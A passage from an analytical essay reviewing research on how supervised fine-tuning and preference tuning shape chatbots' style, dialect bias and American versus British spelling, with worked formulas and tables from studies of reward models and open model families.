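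The replies mostly moved towards standard English, whichever variety the user wrote in. Kou and colleagues also compared how much each training step raised the probability of a reply in the user's variety and of the same reply in standard English, which can reveal differences that the finished text doesn't show. The calculation resembles the one for DPO's implicit reward, but they also applied it to other training steps, and they treat the result as a description of what a step favoured, not as a measurement of a reward. After they adjusted for how probable each reply already was, preference tuning favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten models. The evidence for individual models is weaker, since in the analysis they had planned in advance, the result leaned the same way in nine models but was clearly above zero in only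 two.

Preference tuning showed the same pattern in OLMo 3, one of the ten models, even though its preference data contained no human choices. Training can therefore treat varieties of English differently without reflecting the dialect of any group of annotators.

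## The training stage at which the style appears

Most comparisons of base and tuned models, including those that use Biber's features, treat post-training as a single step, but only preference tuning relies on choices between answers. A style that a model picks up earlier, during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), comes from whoever or whatever wrote the example answers, so it is poor evidence about the people whose choices trained a reward model.

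The contributions of the two stages can be separated exactly. Let *o* be a model's odds of writing "purchase" instead of "buy" in an otherwise identical answer. Then

$$\log \frac{o_{\text{tuned}}}{o_{\text{base}}} = \log \frac{o_{\text{SFT}}}{o_{\text{base}}} + \log \frac{o_{\text{tuned}}}{o_{\text{SFT}}}$$

The last term equals β times the gap in reward, by the reweighting formula, and the term before it depends on the example answers. If the base model writes "purchase" 5% of the time, the SFT model 40% and the tuned model 50%, the odds rise 19-fold in total but only 1.5-fold during preference tuning. With β = 5, a researcher who had only the base and tuned models would infer that annotators chose "purchase" 64% of the time, when the correct figure is 52%.

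The stage at which a style appears doesn't always show whom it came from. OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT both wrote example answers and ranked answers, so a style that appeared during SFT could still point to the people who ranked answers. Meta used a reward model to pick example answers for Llama 2, which brought earlier preferences into SFT. A style that appears during preference tuning need not come from people, since OLMo 3's preference data contained no human choices. Still, knowing the stage rules out many explanations, and researchers can find it for open models whose developers release a copy after each stage.

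### AI-like style in Tülu 3 and OLMo 3

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, used commercial and open-source AI-text detectors to study what post-training adds to a model's writing style. They had base and tuned models continue the openings of human-written essays, news articles, scientific abstracts, stories and opinion pieces. Pangram, the most accurate detector in their tests, flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' texts and 9.2% of the base models' texts as AI-written. Part of that gap comes from prompting, because the tuned models received an instruction and the base models received only the opening. When three pairs of base and tuned models received identical prompts, the tuned models' rates were still 31 to 90 percentage points higher.

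To compare stages, they suppressed one component of the difference between each tuned model and its base model, then recorded how far Pangram's flagging rate fell. They did this for OLMo 3 and for Tülu 3, an openly documented model that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1. The table gives the fall in percentage points, and a negative number means the rate rose. The final stage is reinforcement learning.

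| Genre | Tülu 3, SFT | Tülu 3, DPO | Tülu 3, final | OLMo 3, SFT | OLMo 3, DPO | OLMo 3, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| College essays | 51.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −6.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Fiction | 56.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| News | 12.3 | 12.0 | 28.3 | −23.3 | 3.0 | 11.0 |
| Opinion pieces | 36.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Scientific abstracts | 59.1 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 9.4 | 22.0 | 14.0 |

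Anand and colleagues conclude that the signature is generally strongest after SFT, and that later stages add to it in some genres, especially news and scientific abstracts. Only the Tülu 3 results support the first part of that conclusion. In OLMo 3, the figures after DPO and after the final stage are higher than the SFT figure in every genre. Each figure comes from only 100 texts, so chance could explain differences of a few points.

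The table also doesn't measure how much style each stage adds. It shows zeros for Tülu 3 after DPO because suppressing one component was no longer enough to hide the style. The style was still present, since Pangram flagged 99% of the finished model's texts.

The large SFT figures for Tülu 3 allow a firmer inference. A rate can't fall by 59 points unless it starts at 59% or higher, so Pangram must have flagged more than half of the SFT model's essays, stories and abstracts. If the base model's rate was near the average of 9%, SFT accounts for roughly half or more of the total rise in those genres, before preference tuning began.

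### Replies to users of different varieties

Kou and colleagues, who tested whether models answer people in their own variety of English, also measured how this changed from stage to stage. For each variety, they counted the places in a text where one of its features could occur and calculated the share where it did. They call this share the density, *D*. They then compared replies to a request in the variety with replies to the same request in standard English:

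$$\text{convergence} = \frac{D(\text{replies to variety}) - D(\text{replies to standard})}{D(\text{requests in variety}) - D(\text{requests in standard})}$$

A result of 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means they don't differ at all. The calculation ignores phrases a reply copies from the request.

To measure whether models favour prestigious forms, the researchers averaged the convergence for British spelling and for informal and formal standard English, then subtracted the average for stigmatised varieties, such as African American English and Singlish. This gap shrank in all ten model families, although the researchers had predicted that it would grow, mostly during preference tuning. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, it fell from 0.230 in the base model to 0.141 after SFT and 0.087 after DPO.

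The gap shrank because models stopped matching British spelling and informal writing, though they continued to match formal requests. Convergence to African American English was close to zero throughout, so it had little room to fall, and the gap did not shrink through models learning to answer in dialect.

Which stage did more depends on how one counts, as these results for the same model show:

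| Measure, OLMo 2 (7B) | Base | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, by share of possible places | 0.230 | 0.141 | 0.087 |
| Gap, by features per 100 words | 0.109 | 0.093 | 0.030 |
| Convergence to British spelling | 0.171 | 0.120 | 0.058 |
| Convergence to informal English, base model prompted with a transcript | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| Convergence to informal English, base model prompted in chat format | 0.413 | 0.039 | 0.009 |

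By the first measure, 62% of the fall in the gap happened during SFT, but by the second, only 20% did. For informal English, even the direction of the change during SFT depends on how the researchers prompted the base model. The preference stage gives cleaner evidence because the prompt format stays the same. During that stage, convergence fell in all ten families for informal English and in nine for British spelling.

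The study also compared how formally models reply to different users. After DPO, in 19 of 24 combinations of model and variety, people who wrote in a stigmatised variety received less formal replies than people who wrote equally informal standard English. They didn't receive more formal replies in any combination. After SFT, their replies were less formal in four combinations and more formal in two. This comparison between users doesn't show that replies became less formal overall. The difference is also small. For OLMo 2 and African American English, it was 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1.

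These changes are unlikely to reflect annotators' opinions of particular dialects, because the preference data contained almost no dialect. Software that searched for features of African American English and Singlish found them in 0.81% of the prompts for OLMo 2, and many of those matches were probably false. On the prompts with apparent African American English, the chosen and rejected answers both contained little of it, in about equal amounts. A general preference for polished standard answers could have produced the shift even if no one rejected an answer for its dialect.

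In the four model families where Kou and colleagues also measured SFT, it showed the same leaning towards British and Australian spelling as preference tuning, after they adjusted for how probable each reply already was. In two sizes of OLMo 2, the leaning was stronger in SFT than in preference tuning. A model can therefore acquire a dialect bias by imitating example answers, before it learns from any comparison.

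One experiment directly tested how much dialect a model can learn from preference data. The researchers repeated the preference tuning of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 with extra pairs of replies. In each pair, the prompt and the chosen reply were in the same dialect, either African American English or Singlish, and the rejected reply was the chosen one in standard English. With 20,000 such pairs, 14% of the total, the model hardly changed. Its convergence was 0.015 on the dialect features in the added pairs and no higher than a comparison model's on other features. With 60,000 pairs, a third of the total, convergence on those other features rose by between 0.023 and 0.090 in all four training runs.

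This threshold is far higher than in the study of lists and emojis, where biasing less than 1% of the examples was enough. If larger models behave similarly, annotators who liked their own dialect would need to supply a large share of the comparisons to leave a visible trace.

### "Not X, but Y" in Mandarin

People often complain that chatbots overuse the English pattern "it's not X, it's Y". Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied its Mandarin counterpart, *bushi X, ershi Y*, in *Not X, but When*. They compared five commercial models' answers to 1,061 Chinese prompts with human text such as student essays, exam answers and online forum posts. The models used the pattern 2.38 to 8.68 times per 10,000 Chinese characters, against 0.942 in the human text. The difference is large, although the human figure is based on only 38 occurrences and the human writers were answering different prompts.

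The habit is hard to attribute to one English-speaking workforce. DeepSeek and Qwen, both from Chinese companies, had the highest rates, at 8.68 and 6.75, while GPT had 4.59 and Gemini 3.41. GLM, another Chinese model, had the lowest. Annotators hired in Lagos or Nairobi to judge English answers are unlikely to have compared Mandarin ones. A preference learned in English could still have spread to other languages, as with the verbs that chatbots overuse in many languages, or Chinese developers could have trained on text from American chatbots. In either case, it would no longer be possible to tell from the habit which company's annotators started it.

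A simpler explanation is that the pattern sounds emphatic in both languages and appeals to many judges, human or not. Peng and colleagues tested this by comparing answers that contained the pattern with edited versions that reversed it to "Y, not X". When both versions had equal scores for general quality, three of five reward models scored the original higher in 73–78% of comparisons, excluding ties. A fourth chose each version about equally often, and the fifth usually scored the edited version higher. Claude Sonnet 5.5, acting as a judge, also favoured the original, even when the context gave no reason to reject X. A developer who used such a judge could reinforce the pattern without any human annotators. These results don't settle where "delve" came from, because a single word may have a different history from a sentence pattern.

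The study also followed the pattern through the training of five open model families. It became more frequent during SFT in all five, and again during DPO in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, the two families with that stage. Per 10,000 characters of any kind, the changes were:

| Model | Base to SFT | SFT to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | +0.019 | +0.154 |
| OLMo 2 | +0.077 | +0.124 |

DPO therefore accounts for about 89% of the rise in Tülu 3 and 62% in OLMo 2. But these models rarely use the pattern. Ten of the 12 open models, counting each stage separately, used it fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 Chinese characters, about half the human rate or less. The SFT figure for OLMo 2 is also fragile, because the rise becomes a fall when Peng and colleagues exclude answers that were cut off.

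The preference data only weakly support the idea that models learned the pattern from the choices between answers. In Tülu 3's data, 86 chosen answers and 75 rejected ones contained the pattern, out of about 272,000 pairs. In OLMo 2's, the counts were 253 and 200 out of about 377,000. After the researchers adjusted for the answers' length and share of Chinese text, neither dataset showed a clear preference for the pattern. Its higher counts in chosen answers may reflect a preference for longer answers or answers in Chinese.

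### How much of the drift comes from preference tuning

How much preference tuning contributes to the style depends on what is measured, even within one model family. In Tülu 3, SFT apparently produced about half or more of the rise in AI detection for several genres, while DPO produced most of the rise in "not X, but Y". These results are compatible because a detector responds to many features at once, and a model can learn most of them by imitating polished example answers. Preference tuning can then amplify a habit that appeared only occasionally in those examples.

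The difference between Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 is harder to explain. With the same method, the strongest signature appeared at SFT in one model and at later stages in the other. The two have different base models and training data, and Anand and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the style to any one part of post-training from their comparison.

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, disputes that tuning worsens the style. The study compared the frequencies of 24 features, such as headings, semicolons and "delve into", in text from 13 models with those in human writing. In four pairs of base and tuned models, average overuse rose with tuning in three, by 138%, 174% and 1,194%, and fell by 14% in the other, but none of these differences was statistically significant. A few extreme features dominate the averages, so the test is too weak to show that tuning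 had no effect. However, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used "delve into" more than any other model, at about 178 times the human rate, so post-training can't be responsible for all the overuse.

The evidence suggests that preference tuning contributes substantially to some habits and only a little to others. Measuring its contribution properly would take an experiment like the one Chooi proposes, in which only the preference data differ. Kou and colleagues ran such an experiment on a small scale. Outsiders can compare training stages only in open model families. These are an uncertain guide to commercial models, because most open families lack the "not X, but Y" habit that is so common in commercial ones.

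## Reward models scored on the same text in two dialects

Comparisons of training stages reveal a reward model's preferences only indirectly, through the text that a tuned model writes. When a developer releases the reward model itself, researchers can test its scores. They take an answer in standard American English, rewrite it in another dialect with the same meaning, and have the reward model score both versions as answers to the same prompt *x*:

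$$\Delta = r(x, y_{\text{standard}}) - r(x, y_{\text{dialect}})$$

A positive gap means the standard version scores higher. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.4 predicts that annotators would choose the standard version about 60% of the time. Most tests of this kind use African American English, a variety that many Black Americans speak. It has its own grammatical rules, such as leaving out "is" in "she my sister".

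### Answers converted by rule

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues tested 17 reward models with about 2 to 20 billion parameters. Twelve output a score directly. The other five are chatbots tuned with DPO, so the researchers calculated their implicit rewards. The texts came from RewardBench, a standard test set that pairs a better ("chosen") answer with a worse ("rejected") one for each prompt. The researchers removed examples containing code, which left 1,843.

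Software then converted the prompts and answers into African American English. Ten rules changed the grammar, and ten more changed spellings to reflect pronunciation, such as "the" to "deh". In earlier work, three speakers of the dialect had found each grammar rule at least 91.4% accurate. Linguistics students who speak the dialect had rated social media posts converted with the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but 3.01 for naturalness.

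The researchers first measured accuracy, meaning how often a reward model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. When the prompt and both answers were converted, accuracy fell in all 17 models, by 1 to 7 percentage points (4 on average). The drop was statistically significant in 12 of them.

A fall in accuracy doesn't show a preference for standard English, because both answers were in the same dialect. The conversion may have caused part of the fall, since it affects long answers more than short ones. One prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The chosen answer was a long, polite refusal and the rejected one was "1234". The conversion rules filled the refusal with unusual forms but left "1234" unchanged, and one model then scored "1234" higher. For the prompt "Divide 45 by 9", the correct answer became "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", and a model scored the wrong answer, "22.5",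 above it.

### Converted text and human writing

All 17 models scored the standard version of the answers higher than the converted version, even when the prompt was in African American English. Averaged over the models, the effect size was 0.62 for standard prompts and 0.57 for converted ones, so the prompt's dialect had little effect on the gap.

The penalty was much less consistent for text that people had written. Mire and colleagues tested this on 2,365 passages of African American English, mostly tweets, which people had rewritten in standard English. Six models scored the standard versions significantly higher, nine scored the African American English versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. The Allen Institute's Tülu 2 DPO scored standard English 0.48 standard deviations higher on the converted answers, but scored African American English 0.49 higher on the human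 writing.

Both sets of texts have flaws. The tweets had no prompts, so the models scored them as answers to an empty prompt. Tweets also look little like a chatbot's answers. The converted answers have the right form, but they contain spellings that hardly anyone would use, such as "ufenize" for "euthanize" and "manned" for "manage". A reward model could penalise these simply as misspellings.

Scores from a dialect classifier support that explanation. The classifier, which other researchers built from tweets with known locations, estimates how closely a text resembles African American English on a scale from 0 to 1. The conversion raised the average score for chosen answers only from 0.06 to 0.10. In the human-written pairs, the standard versions averaged 0.19 and the African American English versions 0.39. By this measure, the human-written pairs differed about five times as much in dialect,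 yet only the converted pairs produced a consistent penalty. The classifier may underestimate dialect in long, formal answers, so the comparison is approximate.

### Preference data with almost no dialect

Mire and colleagues also ran the classifier on the preference data behind the 13 models for which they could find public training data, sampling up to 30,000 examples from each dataset. The averages were between 0.05 and 0.08, close to the 0.06 average for the standard English answers in RewardBench. By this measure, the preference data looked like standard English, so the scores don't mean that 5–8% of the text was in African American English.

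These data, like those for OLMo 2, therefore offered almost no chance to choose for or against the dialect. Annotators in Manila, Nairobi or Chicago might all prefer correct spelling, and that preference alone could lead a reward model to penalize "deh".

Even a real bias against answers in a dialect would not rule out that the annotators spoke that dialect. *Rejected Dialects* cites a 2025 study by Finch and colleagues in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English.

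### The same answer to a question in two dialects

Yang tested ten newer reward models from three developers on 1,200 reasoning problems, each written in both standard and African American English. The question changed dialect while the answer stayed the same. The average difference in score between the two versions was statistically significant in eight models. Five of these scored the answer higher when the question was in standard English, and three when it was in African American English.

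The direction of the gap also depended on the type of problem. A positive gap means that standard English scored higher. Averaged over all ten models, the gap was +0.43 for programming problems, +0.04 for mathematics, −0.08 for logic and −0.14 for planning. The figure for mathematics was not significant, and all the effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. Yang reports that every model switched direction between tasks.

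These gaps are hard to interpret because they compare scores for different prompts. Adding a constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt doesn't change the choices that a reward model predicts. But if someone added *c*₁ for the standard question *x*₁ and *c*₂ for the dialect question *x*₂, the measured gap would change:

$$[r(x_1, y) + c_1] - [r(x_2, y) + c_2] = [r(x_1, y) - r(x_2, y)] + (c_1 - c_2)$$

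Annotators' choices therefore don't determine the size or even the direction of this gap. They can affect it only indirectly, through how the model generalises from one prompt to another. In principle, the gap wouldn't change a chatbot's English either.

The gap also varies between reward models that learned from the same choices:

| Developer and size | Starting model | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
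| Allen Institute, 8B | Llama 3.1, base | +0.41 |
| Allen Institute, 8B | Llama 3.1 Instruct | −0.19 |
| Skywork, 4B | Qwen3 | +0.32 |
| Skywork, 8B | Qwen3 | +0.48 |
| Skywork, 3B | Llama 3.2 Instruct | −0.03 |
| Skywork, 8B | Llama 3.1 Instruct | −0.22 |

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two Allen Institute models were trained. Both learned from the same 350,000 or so comparisons, about 270,000 of them judged by GPT-4o. One started from the base version of Llama 3.1, and the other from the version Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. The change from +0.41 to −0.19 therefore came from the starting model, or possibly from different training settings, and not from different preference data. Meta's annotators could have contributed to the change through the instruction-tuned version, but that tuning also changed many other things.

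The four Skywork models in the table were all trained on the same 26 million comparisons, according to *Skywork-Reward-V2*. The two built on Qwen scored answers higher when the questions were in standard English. Of the two built on Llama, one did the opposite and the other showed no significant gap. Anyone who inferred the annotators' dialect from the direction of the gap would therefore attribute the same comparisons to two different populations.

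### Single words as answers

Yang also had the reward models score single tokens, using a method from Christian and colleagues. Each token was the whole answer to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens that appeared only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than tokens that appeared only in standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". All ten models showed this overall difference, including those that scored answers higher after standard questions.

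The two results don't contradict each other, because the tests measure different things. The test with whole problems changes the dialect of the question and keeps the answer the same. The test with tokens keeps the question the same and changes the answer, so the scores are comparable, but the answers also differ in meaning. "Regardless", for example, isn't the standard form of "lil". "Regardless" and "Calculate" are strange answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, so they could score badly for reasons unrelated to dialect.

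The way software splits words into tokens adds to the problem. In Yang's example, "building" can be a single token, while "buildin'" splits into "build", "in" and an apostrophe. If "build" never appeared as a separate token in the standard texts, it would count as a dialect token, although it is a standard English word.

A reward model scores an answer as a whole rather than adding up scores for each word. It could give "lil" a high score as a one-word answer and still score "a lil error in line 4" below "a small error in line 4". A researcher would therefore learn little about whether annotators' choices favoured a word like "delve" from the score of that word alone. Comparing the scores of full answers that differ only in that word would give much better evidence.

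Yang's figures for other varieties show how misleading isolated tokens could be. Relative to standard tokens, those from Chicano English (a variety that many Mexican Americans speak) scored highest, with an average effect size of 0.44. Singapore English followed at 0.40, African American English at 0.24, Appalachian English at 0.14 and Indian English at 0.03. If this ranking were used to identify the annotators, it would suggest that they were Mexican American or Singaporean rather than Indian, a conclusion that nothing else known about these reward models supports.

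### Performance gaps between American, Indian and Nigerian English

Before these tests of reward models, *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) studied how post-training affects chatbots' understanding of different varieties of English. (This Yang is Diyi Yang of Stanford University, who did not write *The Dialect Tax*.) The study used transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word. The players were American, Indian or Nigerian. A model read each transcript up to just before the correct guess and then had to name the word.

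The base models did about equally poorly on American, Nigerian and Indian transcripts, with about 5% of guesses correct for Llama 2 and 8% for Mistral. Post-training generally improved accuracy, but it helped most with American English, and the gap between groups grew from about 1 percentage point to as much as 17.1. Most of the change happened during supervised fine-tuning. In one model built on Mistral, that stage raised accuracy by 36.3 points for American transcripts, 27.9 for Nigerian and 20.3 for Indian ones. Preference tuning had much smaller effects.

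Newer models still have dialect gaps. Yang found that when eight tuned models, including GPT-5.5, could reason step by step, their accuracy was 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points lower on questions in African American English.

The 2024 results don't show that the annotators were American, because the feedback for preference tuning came from GPT-4 for three of the four chatbots that Ryan and colleagues followed through training. The fourth, Llama 2 Chat, was tuned on human annotators' choices, but Meta never released its SFT version, so outsiders can't isolate the effect of those choices. Tülu 2 DPO, which favoured standard English by 0.48 standard deviations on the converted answers in *Rejected Dialects*, was one of the three tuned on GPT-4's feedback, so its penalty didn't come from annotators' choices.

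Ryan and colleagues also found a reward model whose preferences looked distinctly American. They collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and used the reward model for the chatbot Starling to score answers naming each of 181 countries. For the countries that also appeared in Gallup polls of US adults, its ranking correlated closely with the public's (0.93 for the 2017 poll and 0.85 for the 2023 poll). But this reward model was also trained on GPT-4's judgments. GPT-4 might have picked up American opinions from web text or from its own annotators, and the reward model's scores can't show which.

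Starling, the chatbot tuned with this reward model, did not learn the ranking, and its preferences among countries stayed close to those of other models built on Mistral. Ryan and colleagues suggest that questions like these rarely came up during tuning, so tuning did not change the answers. Someone who studied only the chatbot's text would have missed one of the reward model's clearest preferences.

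### Possible sources of a penalty

A reward model could also inherit a dialect penalty from the language model it started as. Yang measured how well nine base models predicted the reasoning problems in each variety. All nine predicted the African American English versions less well, by an average of 0.56 on a logarithmic scale, so the typical token was about 57% as probable as in standard English (e^−0.56 ≈ 0.57). No annotator had yet compared these models' answers. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports a similar bias in six language models, all of which assigned a higher probability to a standard continuation than to one in the dialect, even after a passage in African American English.

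But low probability can't be the whole explanation. The Llama and Qwen base models in Yang's test all assigned lower probability to African American English, yet Skywork's reward models built on the two families didn't show the same gap.

Language models that replace annotators can add their own bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models rated the writers of tweets on various traits. They tended to give those who wrote in African American English lower scores for positive traits and higher scores for negative ones. A developer who used such a model to choose between answers could introduce a dialect penalty into the preference data if some of the answers contained dialect.

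Annotators' taste could still be the cause, but it doesn't fit the results well. If one population's dislike of African American English had produced the penalty, the penalty should appear in human writing as well as in converted text, and in every reward model trained on the same choices. The effect should also be in the same direction for logic problems and programming problems. People do accept dialect more readily in some situations than in others, so their preference could vary with the topic. But in Yang's test the dialect was in the question, which annotators don't choose.

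## American and British English in the training data

Spelling could be a clearer clue to annotators' origins than most other features of a chatbot's English. Contractions and long nouns vary with register, and the converted answers in *Rejected Dialects* contained spellings that hardly anyone uses. But "colour" and "color" are both correct, mean the same thing and suit both formal and informal writing. Schools in Nigeria, Kenya and India teach British conventions, while those in the United States and the Philippines teach American ones. If annotators prefer the spelling they learned, their choices could distinguish these two groups of countries, though not Nigeria from Kenya.

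People don't always keep the spelling they learned, however. Gonçalves, Loureiro-Porto and colleagues (2018), in *Mapping the Americanization of English in space and time*, compared American and British forms in about 31 million tweets from around the world. They suggest that people taught British spelling tend to keep it but pick up American vocabulary from films and television. They also cite research that found a drift towards American spelling in Nigerian English. Even an annotator who writes "colour" may not mind "color".

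### Matched words and the DIALIGN score

The most thorough count of American and British forms in training data is in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, by Nayeem and Rafiei of the University of Alberta. They compiled 1,813 pairs of equivalent American and British words. Of these, 1,538 differ only in spelling, such as "traveler" and "traveller", and 275 are different words, such as "elevator" and "lift". The American share of a pair is the number of times the American form occurs in a collection of text, divided by the total for both forms.

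Some of the words are poor markers of either variety. British programmers write "program", and Americans use "lift" as a verb. Pairs like "organize" and "organise" make up 11.58% of the list, although many British writers use "-ize". Gonçalves and colleagues left nearly all such verbs out of their own list for this reason. An American share of 75% therefore doesn't mean that Americans wrote three-quarters of a collection.

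Nayeem and Rafiei also devised a score, DIALIGN, that responds to phrasing as well as single words. A program splits a text into all its sequences of two to five words and discards those that contain names or consist only of very common words, such as "of the". It then looks up how frequent each remaining sequence is in American and in British books from 1950 to 2022, and drops any that is missing from either. Each sequence *g* that is left contributes

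$$s(g) = \left|\log_2 \frac{f_A}{f_B}\right| \times \frac{|f_A - f_B|}{f_A + f_B} \times b$$

where *f*_A and *f*_B are its frequencies in American and British books. The logarithm is 1 if the sequence is twice as frequent in one set of books as in the other, and 2 if it is four times as frequent. The fraction reduces the weight of sequences that are almost equally common in both. The factor *b* is 1.5 if the sequence contains a word from the list of pairs, and 1 otherwise.

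The sentence "Organise your vacation" mixes a British spelling with an American word. With invented frequencies per billion words, and both words on the list, its sequences contribute as follows:

| Sequence | American books | British books | Log ratio | Fraction | *b* | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "organise your" | 1 | 4 | −2 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 1.8 (British) |
| "your vacation" | 8 | 1 | 3 | 0.78 | 1.5 | 3.5 (American) |
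| "organise your vacation" | 0 | 1 | – | – | – | dropped |

The program adds up the American and the British contributions separately and calculates the American part of the total:

$$P_{\text{American}} = \frac{3.5}{3.5 + 1.8} \approx 0.66$$

Since this is above one half, DIALIGN classifies the sentence as American.

In a test on 1,500 short news passages, half from HuffPost's US news and half from the BBC's coverage of England, DIALIGN classified 93.18% correctly. Without the fraction and the bonus for listed words, accuracy was 91.31%. DIALIGN's published error rates imply that it mistook about 10% of the British passages for American and 4% of the American ones for British. Some of the accuracy may come from differences in the subjects the two outlets cover, since a phrase like "the school board" suggests an American story whatever the writer's dialect.

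### American and British shares before and after pretraining

Nayeem and Rafiei examined six collections of text that developers use to train base models. For each collection, the table gives the average share of American variants across the spelling and vocabulary pairs, and the percentage of 10,000 sampled documents that DIALIGN classified as American.

| Collection | Contents | Spelling | Vocabulary | DIALIGN |
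|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus | Unpublished novels | 86.8% | 75.0% | 79.9% |
| Wikipedia | Encyclopedia articles | 72.9% | 61.4% | 72.2% |
| C4 | Web pages | 75.1% | 67.0% | 73.7% |
| RefinedWeb | Web pages | 77.3% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| RedPajama | Mixed | 76.0% | 66.1% | 72.4% |
| Dolma | Mixed | 77.3% | 67.8% | 75.1% |

*On the Effects of Regional Spelling Conventions in Retrieval Models* (2023) reports a fairly similar result from a separate count. Of the C4 documents counted, 70% had only American forms and 30% had only British ones. A base model has therefore usually seen about three American spellings for every British one before any annotator influences it.

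The 21 public post-training datasets in the audit also use mostly American forms. They contain nearly 29 million occurrences of the listed words, of which 76.17% are American. In the datasets of preferences, reward-model feedback and safety judgments, the share is 80.94%. These percentages depend heavily on a few common words. If every pair counts equally, the American share across all 21 datasets is 88.55% for spelling and 76.22% for vocabulary. The overall share can be lower than both only if some very frequent pairs lean more towards British forms. One such pair is "mail" and "post", which the researchers removed from OpenAI's summary comparisons because "post" there often meant a post on a website.

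The individual datasets don't support reading the higher American share in preference data as a sign of American annotators. Anthropic's comparisons, which came mostly from people in the United States, have an American share of 78.87%. The share is higher in UltraFeedback (82.69%) and Nectar (85.09%), where GPT-4 rather than people judged the chatbot answers.

Who wrote the text seems to matter more, though not consistently. Employees of the US software company Databricks wrote Dolly, which has the lowest share of the 21 datasets, at 65.29%. A chatbot wrote the answers in WizardLM's dataset, which has the highest, at 89.72%. But volunteers wrote the OpenAssistant conversations, which have a share of 83.08%. The datasets also cover different subjects, and one with many questions about computer programs will look more American for that reason alone.

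### What models predict and write

Base models already lean toward American English. Nayeem and Rafiei took pairs of sentences such as "The word is color" and "The word is colour", kept the pairs in which a model splits both sentences into the same number of tokens, and measured the probability the model assigned to each version. They tested the base and tuned versions of five models, and all ten assigned a higher probability to the American version in every pair.

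The gap was larger in the tuned version of all five. For Llama 3.1 8B, it grew from 0.189 to 0.264 per token on a logarithmic scale. In a sentence of five tokens, that makes the American version about 2.6 times as probable as the British one before post-training and 3.7 times after it:

$$e^{5 \times 0.189} \approx 2.6, \qquad e^{5 \times 0.264} \approx 3.7$$

The comparison skips the stages in between, so the increase may not come from preference tuning. Post-training can also make a model more confident in general, which widens the gaps between options it already ranked, so the increase could occur without a new preference for American spelling.

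The researchers asked ten tuned models, most of them from 2024 and early 2025, to answer 300 search-engine questions and 300 Reddit questions in 50 words each. They had removed any question that contained a word from their list. DIALIGN classified 69–79% of the answers to search questions and 66–77% of the answers to Reddit questions as American.

Asking GPT-4o for British English cut the American share from 79% to 45% on search questions and from 77% to 35% on Reddit questions. Some of the remainder is probably misclassification, given DIALIGN's errors on British news. The same request hardly changed StableLM 2, a small model from a British company, whose American share on search questions went from 74% to 70%. StableLM 2 splits every word on the list into tokens exactly as GPT-4 does, because its developers reused an American token vocabulary. A model's English is evidently no more reliable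 as a sign of its developer's country than of its annotators' country.

### Why the totals can't identify the annotators

Most of the answers annotators choose between were written by models, which already tend to use American English. The annotators' choices determine which answers are labelled "chosen", but not how many answers in the preference data are in American or British English.

Suppose that 80% of candidate answers use American spelling and 20% British, and that the two answers in a pair are independent. Then 64% of pairs are entirely American, 4% are entirely British and 32% are mixed. Annotators can express a preference about spelling only in the mixed pairs:

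| How often annotators pick the British answer in a mixed pair | British share of chosen answers | British share of rejected answers | British share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20% |
| 60% | 23.2% | 16.8% | 20% |
| 90% | 32.8% | 7.2% | 20% |

A count of both chosen and rejected answers gives the same total whatever the annotators prefer. In a count of only the chosen answers, most are still American even if the annotators nearly always pick British spelling. Nayeem and Rafiei don't specify which answers they counted, but neither kind of count could show that the annotators were American.

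Annotators who write their own prompts face much the same choice. Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, sent GPT-3.5 Turbo about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English, including letters by Nigerian, Kenyan and Indian writers. In all eight varieties other than standard American and African American English, British spelling was 13 to 63 percentage points less common in the replies than in the messages. For standard British English, the drop was about 40 points. An annotator in Nairobi who asked about her "favourite colour" could easily have had to choose between two answers that both used American spelling.

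The American default counts somewhat against a strong, shared preference for British spelling among annotators. Under the reweighting formula with β = 5, annotators who picked the British answer in 60% of mixed pairs would raise a chatbot's use of British spelling from 20% to about 65%. Chatbots that still write American English by default probably didn't learn from such choices, unless β was small or their developers asked for American spelling. But their annotators could still have had a British-style education and not minded which spelling an answer used.

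### Comparing chosen answers with rejected ones

A researcher could learn more by looking only at pairs in which one answer has British spelling and the other American, and counting how often annotators chose the British one. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so a question about London or a user who writes "colour" affects them equally.

Spellings should be counted by answer rather than by word, because models tend to keep to one convention within an answer. In *Spelling convention sensitivity in neural language models* (2023), Google's T5 model tended to continue in whichever convention an earlier word had set, though less reliably for British spelling. An answer with ten instances of "colour" therefore represents roughly one choice of spelling.

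Annotators with no preference would pick the British answer half the time. A researcher would need about 3,400 pairs with one British and one American answer to have an 80% chance of detecting a preference of 52.4%, the figure that Juzek and Ward found for word-heavy abstracts. Large preference datasets could contain that many, but the two answers in a pair often come from the same model, so they may rarely differ in spelling.

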